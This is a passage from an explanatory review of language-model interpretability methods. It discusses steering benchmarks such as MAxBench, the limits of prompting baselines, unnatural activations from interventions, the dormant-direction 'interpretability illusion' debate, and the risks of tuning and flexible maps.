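| Difference in means, one direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |

The spline through all seven days scored highest on Gemma-3-27B. On Gemma-3-1B, a spline also beat the affine methods, the best of which scored 1.81. On Qwen, the seven-day spline beat the best affine method by 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation of either score. On Llama, all five affine methods beat the seven-day spline.

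According to the paper's discussion, splines perform best on this concept when they have the complete set of days, but this isn't true for Llama. The abstract's weaker claim that manifold steering is "competitive with the best methods when applicable" fits the results better. The comparison is fairer when some days are missing, and in that case the spline ties with the best of the five affine methods on Gemma-3-27B and does worse than all five on Llama and Qwen.

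A plane and a circle may score so similarly because MAxBench samples them in much the same way. If the days form a ring, an affine method that finds its plane draws points around the ring's centre, with every angle equally likely, while the spline draws points evenly along the ring. If the day the model writes depends mainly on the angle, both procedures will produce each day about equally often. A high score for the plane is therefore not evidence against a ring.

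### Members that were missing from the data

Appapogu and colleagues' counts of unseen members, those in the steered text that were missing from the data, give another view of coverage. These are the averages for animals:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine methods | 60–72 | 29–35 | 22–26 | 31–34 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 61 | 19 | 64 | 59 |
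| SAE features | 36 | 57 | 34 | 28 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 41 | 43 | 29 | 21 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction | 6 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The MAxBench paper highlights factor analysis and the mixture of factor analysers as the methods that produce the most unseen members. This fits the Gemma-3-1B results fairly well, although pairwise difference in means ties with factor analysis on animals. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE features produced the most unseen members for all four concepts compared, while the mixture produced only 2 unseen vehicles and 9 unseen plants.

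These counts are also a problem for the claim that subspaces have better coverage than directions. On Gemma-3-27B and Llama, the difference-in-means direction produced more unseen animals than most or all of the affine methods, even though fewer of its answers mentioned an animal. On Gemma-3-27B, it also produced more unseen vehicles than any affine method.

Even common animals such as dogs and cats count as unseen members, because the dataset lists only 30 animals and its five mammals are the beaver, lion, giraffe, horse and koala. The language model's training covered many animals, so pushing it towards animals as a topic may produce some that aren't on the list, whatever the shape of the representation.

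The versions of the data that leave out a whole category allow a much stricter test. If researchers recovered a representation from data without birds, and the model then wrote about birds as often as about mammals, the shape would clearly extend beyond the data used to find it. Appapogu and colleagues publish only totals for each concept, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

### Random nouns

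On Gemma-3-1B and Llama, scores for the control list of random everyday nouns rose with the number of directions, while the affine methods' scores for real concepts stayed mostly flat. This contrast is some of the paper's best evidence that the real concepts have a low-dimensional shape.

Some real concepts scored below the random nouns on Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods on Qwen. For those concepts, the results are no evidence that the methods found a shape specific to the concept. Unrelated nouns can apparently score about as high as some of the concepts included in the 1.45 average on Gemma-3-27B, so the average may be less impressive than it looks.

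The control's random nouns include "bird", "bus", "train" and "apple", which are examples of three of the real concepts. A list without such words would make a cleaner comparison. It would also help to know how the judge decided whether an answer contained the "concept" of random nouns, since the paper gives a rubric for each of the six real concepts but not for the control.

### What prompting's lead means

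For the prompting baseline, Appapogu and colleagues use a prompt instead of editing the activations. They name the concept, ask the model to make it the central subject of a one-sentence answer, and give three examples. In one, an answer about why humans came to believe in God mentions lions and hawks.

On the three larger models, prompting gave concept ratings of 1.95 to 1.99, so nearly every answer contained the concept. The affine methods reached at most 1.34. Their lower scores don't mean that the models can't write fluent and varied answers about animals or countries, since they do so when prompted. The scores could be lower because of the wrong shape, the wrong layer or the steering procedure, and the MAxBench score can't separate these causes. Prompting also has practical advantages, because it can affect every layer and remains in the context throughout the answer, while MAxBench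 steers at one layer and mostly affects the opening words.

On the larger models, prompting produced a wider range of individual members than the affine methods but spread them less evenly over the categories. Its category diversity was 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the affine methods. Sampling from a subspace may therefore have an advantage for someone who wants examples from every category, which the overall score does not show.

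Success at prompting is a poor measure of how well a model represents a concept. When prompted, Gemma-3-1B got a concept rating of only 0.67 with perfect fluency, so it mostly wrote good sentences that ignored the requested topic. Steering the same model with pairwise difference in means gave a rating of 1.64. The model evidently has usable information about these concepts but often fails to follow an instruction to write about them. In the larger models, high prompting scores show that the models follow the instruction well, but not whether the concept is a direction, a plane or a set of clusters.

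Other comparisons also measure control separately from representation. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* measures how well methods recognise 500 concepts in text. Difference in means has an average AUC of 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940, both slightly ahead of prompting at 0.929. Prompting doesn't always lead in steering either. On the steering leaderboard from September 2025, HyperSteer, which trains a second network to generate steering vectors, scored 0.917 against 0.894 for prompting.

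Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, compared the accuracy of steered models' answers with the structure behind those answers. They asked people and two Gemma 2 models which of two items was more similar to a third, either in size or in kind, using 46 roughly round things such as fruits and balls. They steered the models with prompts, difference in means, SAE features (on the smaller model only) and task vectors, which encode a task instead of a concept. For each method, they built a two-dimensional map of the items from the model's answers and compared it with a map built from the human answers.

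Prompting gave the most accurate answers, but no method produced maps that matched the human ones well, especially for size. People judging size were still influenced by kind, while some prompts led the models to judge size almost on its own. On the larger model, difference in means and task vectors were about equally accurate, but the maps from difference in means shared 44% of their variance with the human maps, compared with 10% for task vectors. Studdiford and colleagues inferred these maps from the models' answers, not their activations, so the maps don't show the shape of a concept inside the model.

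## When an intervention gives a misleading score

Researchers can change an activation by steering or by patching, which copies part of the activation from one input into the activation from another. They then treat the resulting output as evidence of how the model normally works. This inference can fail if the changed activation triggers computations that ordinary text never does, or if researchers try so many maps or settings that one is bound to produce the behaviour they want. The score can then be high for a wrong representation or low for a right one.

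### Activations that ordinary text never produces

MAxBench favours sampled points whose lengths are within the range of real activations. But an activation has thousands of coordinates, so a point can have a realistic length and still be far from any real activation. In the earlier example with the days of the week on the circle (cos θ, sin θ, 5), every day has a length of √26, or about 5.1. The point (0, 0, −5.1) has about the same length but lies on the opposite side of the origin from all seven days.

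Combining two real activations can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for patching individual coordinates in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the activations for a concept fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If researchers take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. Every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes contains some pair of activations that causes this problem.

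Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on real models: adding a difference in means, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS, the method that learns a subspace from interventions. They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three interventions, the distance was larger than in a baseline that compared the natural activations with themselves.

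Interventions that produce departures from ordinary activations aren't invalid for that reason, because some departures are harmless. If W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to an activation doesn't change W's output. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 4 to 1 has no effect, even if the new combination of coordinates never occurs in ordinary text. Whether a departure matters depends on what the researchers are claiming.

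A small network from the same paper illustrates a harmful case. Its activations have four coordinates. Inputs of class A give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is above zero. The first A activation turns on u₁, the second turns on u₂, and neither B activation turns on any unit. No natural input turns on u₃.

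The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A, the intended answer. But the only active unit is u₃, so the network produces this answer in a way it never does for real members of A. A test based only on the answer would count this as a success.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the steered activation onto the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural activations. The projected activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At this point all three units are off and the network no longer answers A. They conclude that the original effect came from steering the activation outside the natural distribution.

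The check seems too strict, however. Steering the second B activation turns on u₁, which real members of A also use, but the projection moves the steered activation to the same point and removes that effect too. That point is also the average of the two natural A activations, so the network doesn't classify the average of class A as A. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, like the centre of the ring of weekdays. Grant and colleagues mention another safeguard, checking which units an intervention turns on, which would identify u₃ directly.

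An intervention can also look harmless on the tested prompts but cause unwanted behavior on others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The steered activation still gives A when this number is below 0.75 but gives C when it is higher, whereas natural activations never give C while the number is below 1. Testing every context is impossible, so the researchers recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and trying it in several contexts.

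They also try to reduce the departure during training. For each intervention, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the combination of values the intervention should produce. They average these to get a target t and add a penalty to the training of DAS:

penalty = ½ ‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

where ĥ is the patched activation. In a 7B language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy, the share of patched answers that match the prediction. On artificial data with ten classes, training with a modified penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both versions had accuracies above 99%. Larger departures in training also predicted lower accuracy when the researchers transferred the learned subspace to other classes (R² = 0.73). However, Grant and colleagues warn that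 a smaller departure doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

MAxBench's fluency rating gives some protection, since an activation that makes the model write gibberish lowers the score. But it wouldn't detect an intervention that produces a fluent sentence about owls through unnatural activations. Researchers could check for this by comparing the steered activations, at the edited layer and later ones, with activations from unsteered text about animals. They should compare the interpolated activation as well as the sampled point, because a mixture of two natural activations may be unnatural.

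### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Intervening on a subspace can change a model's answer as intended even if the subspace doesn't carry the concept in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how to construct such a case from two directions. The first is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it stays constant on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

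Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. To patch along a unit vector v, researchers compute

h̃ = h + [v · (h′ − h)] v

where h′ is the activation they copy from. Suppose they copy from the input 5 into the input 1, so that h′ = (5, 0, 5) and h = (1, 0, 1):

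| Direction | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third coordinate (carries the signal) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along either of the first two directions alone has no effect. Patching along a combination of the two uses the variation in the first coordinate to move the second away from zero, and the output becomes 5. Patching the third coordinate gives the same output, so we can't tell from the output which direction the network normally uses.

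To detect this illusion, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a null-space part, which has no effect on the next step, and a row-space part, which is the rest. They then patch along the row-space part alone. If that part is dormant, most of the effect should disappear.

Makelov and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the residual stream to pass on the position of the repeated name. The MLP in layer 8, a small network within the layer, seemed to play almost no part. They nevertheless used DAS to search for a direction in this MLP that would make the model prefer the wrong name.

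They measured how much patching reduced the difference d between the scores (logits) of the right and wrong names:

reduction = 1 − d after / d before

A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
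| Its row-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its null-space part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its row-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept about nine-tenths of its effect after the same change. Patching the whole MLP activation also didn't reproduce the effect of patching the single direction inside it. This mismatch is a simple warning sign, because patching the whole activation copies everything that patching the direction could copy.

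At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output, so there are many possible disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that similar illusions probably exist in every MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate a feature. They consider subspaces of the residual stream less prone to the problem.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". Natural activations can vary in directions that have no effect on the next step (its null space), so a correct direction may well lie partly in that space. The paper argues that the supposed illusions are facts about how networks distribute information, and that a good method should be able to discover them.

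Wu and colleagues also argue that the row-space check rejects the correct direction in Makelov and colleagues' own example. That direction is the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), and its projection onto the row space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears. They add that rescaling the vector to unit length, as the original code does, would make the loss larger.

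The arithmetic doesn't support this last claim. Rescaled to unit length, the row-space part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so none of the effect is lost. But the check then also passes the illusory direction, because a network with one output has only one row-space direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. So this example is too small to show whether the check works. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, because its MLP can pass on up to 768 directions and the check separated the two candidates.

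Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. They consider a change in 4.2% of answers a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right without an intervention. In their own work on another model, interchange accuracy was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer. Three parts that each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer, even if none could alone.

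Both sides accept that such directions exist and can change outputs. They disagree about whether a direction counts as a representation if it affects the output only under an intervention. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the three coordinates can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They say that in a language model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), so the two sides overlap.

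Makelov and colleagues seem to have the better argument when the claim is about what the model does on ordinary text. A dormant direction doesn't vary on that text, so it can't distinguish one input from another. It could still be useful for steering.

Most of MAxBench's methods are less exposed to this problem than DAS. Averages of natural activations don't differ along a dormant direction, so difference in means can't find one. PCA's leading directions also exclude dormant directions, because they add no variance. ReFT-r1 is more exposed because it learns its direction partly from the model's output. Researchers could test a direction ReFT-r1 has learned by checking whether natural activations vary along the part of it that produces the effect.

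### When the map can take any shape

DAS looks for a linear subspace, so it can miss a concept with a curved representation. Allowing non-linear maps between activations and variables avoids the assumption of linearity, but can make the test too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can align a neural network with any causal model of a task. Grant and colleagues note that this result depends on several assumptions and makes it unclear what we can learn from non-linear interventions.

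The earlier addition example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has memorised that 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77, without working out whether to carry a one. A flexible map could encode the activation for the first sum as "carry 1, sum 17 + 25" and the activation for the second as "carry 0, sum 30 + 47". If researchers copy the carry from the second sum into the first, they get "carry 0, sum 17 + 25", for which the causal model predicts 32.

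No real input has this code, so the map can translate it into any unused activation. That activation could be close to the one for 15 + 17, which would make the model answer 32. The test would count this as a success, although the model has no variable for the carry and the map itself computed the answer that the causal model requires.

This trick needs a different activation for every input and enough activations that produce each required answer. It shows only that a suitable map exists. Training might not find that map, and the map might not work on new sums. Testing it on new sums would therefore reveal whether it had only memorised the old ones. A stricter check would fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, or to a deliberately wrong causal model. If the score stayed high, most of it would come from the map rather than the network. Researchers can also restrict the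 map, but that again means assuming something about the shape of the representation.

MAxBench is much less prone to this problem because it doesn't fit a map to a causal model. Its methods return simple shapes from incomplete data, and most of them never use the language model's output.

However, the MAxBench score doesn't require a simple shape. Someone could submit a list of recorded activations, one for each of the 25 animals that remain when a category is left out, and draw from the list at random. If each activation made the model name its own animal equally often, instance diversity would be log 25 / log 150 = 0.64 and category diversity log 5 / log 7 = 0.83. The total of 1.47 is close to the affine methods' average, even though the list doesn't describe the space between the recorded points.

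Such a list could not target the missing category, so scoring the left-out values separately would expose the list. Methods could still return any shape.

### Strength, layer, prompts and rival vectors

Even a simple shape's score can be the result of tuning. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure needs tuned settings to steer reliably. They tune the strength α and try two ways of sampling from SAE features, either combining the features into a subspace or picking a single feature for each sample. They report whichever does better, though the difference is slight.

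The more intervention settings researchers try, the more likely they are to find one that works by luck. If a useless direction had a 5% chance of looking successful at each of twenty independent settings, it would have a 64% chance of looking successful at least once. Real settings aren't independent, so the risk is probably smaller. Tuning random directions the same way and testing the best ones on new prompts would show how much of a score comes from the search.

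The choice of layer can also make a correct representation look wrong. Because MAxBench tests only one layer of each model, a low score could mean that the method failed or that the concept is easier to steer at another layer. Repeating the test at several layers would help separate these explanations, provided the researchers report all the results and not just the best.

Another benchmark, *FaithSteerBench* (2026), stress-tests steering under conditions closer to real use. Appapogu and colleagues list it among evaluations that check whether steering uses a concept, but not whether it covers the whole concept. Such tests therefore complement a diversity score but can't replace it.

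Even if a steering vector works consistently, other vectors may work just as well. Suppose a vector s works and another vector n has no effect on the output wherever researchers add it. Then s + n works as well as s. If n is perpendicular to s and three times as long, the cosine between s and s + n is 1/√10, or about 0.32, although the two vectors produce identical text. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, two perpendicular directions also gave the same patched output.

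The residual stream may have few directions with no effect, because every later layer can use it. But directions with a very small effect, or a narrow set of prompts, would still make the steering vector hard to determine. Two vectors can have the same effect on five prompts and different effects on a sixth, as in Grant and colleagues' example where the answer depended on the context.

Researchers who claim to have found the direction for a concept should estimate it several times from different samples of text. They should then compare the angles between the resulting vectors, and the text the model writes on new prompts when steered with each one. If the vectors produce similar text but point in different directions, the steering is reliable, but the experiment hasn't determined which direction the model uses.
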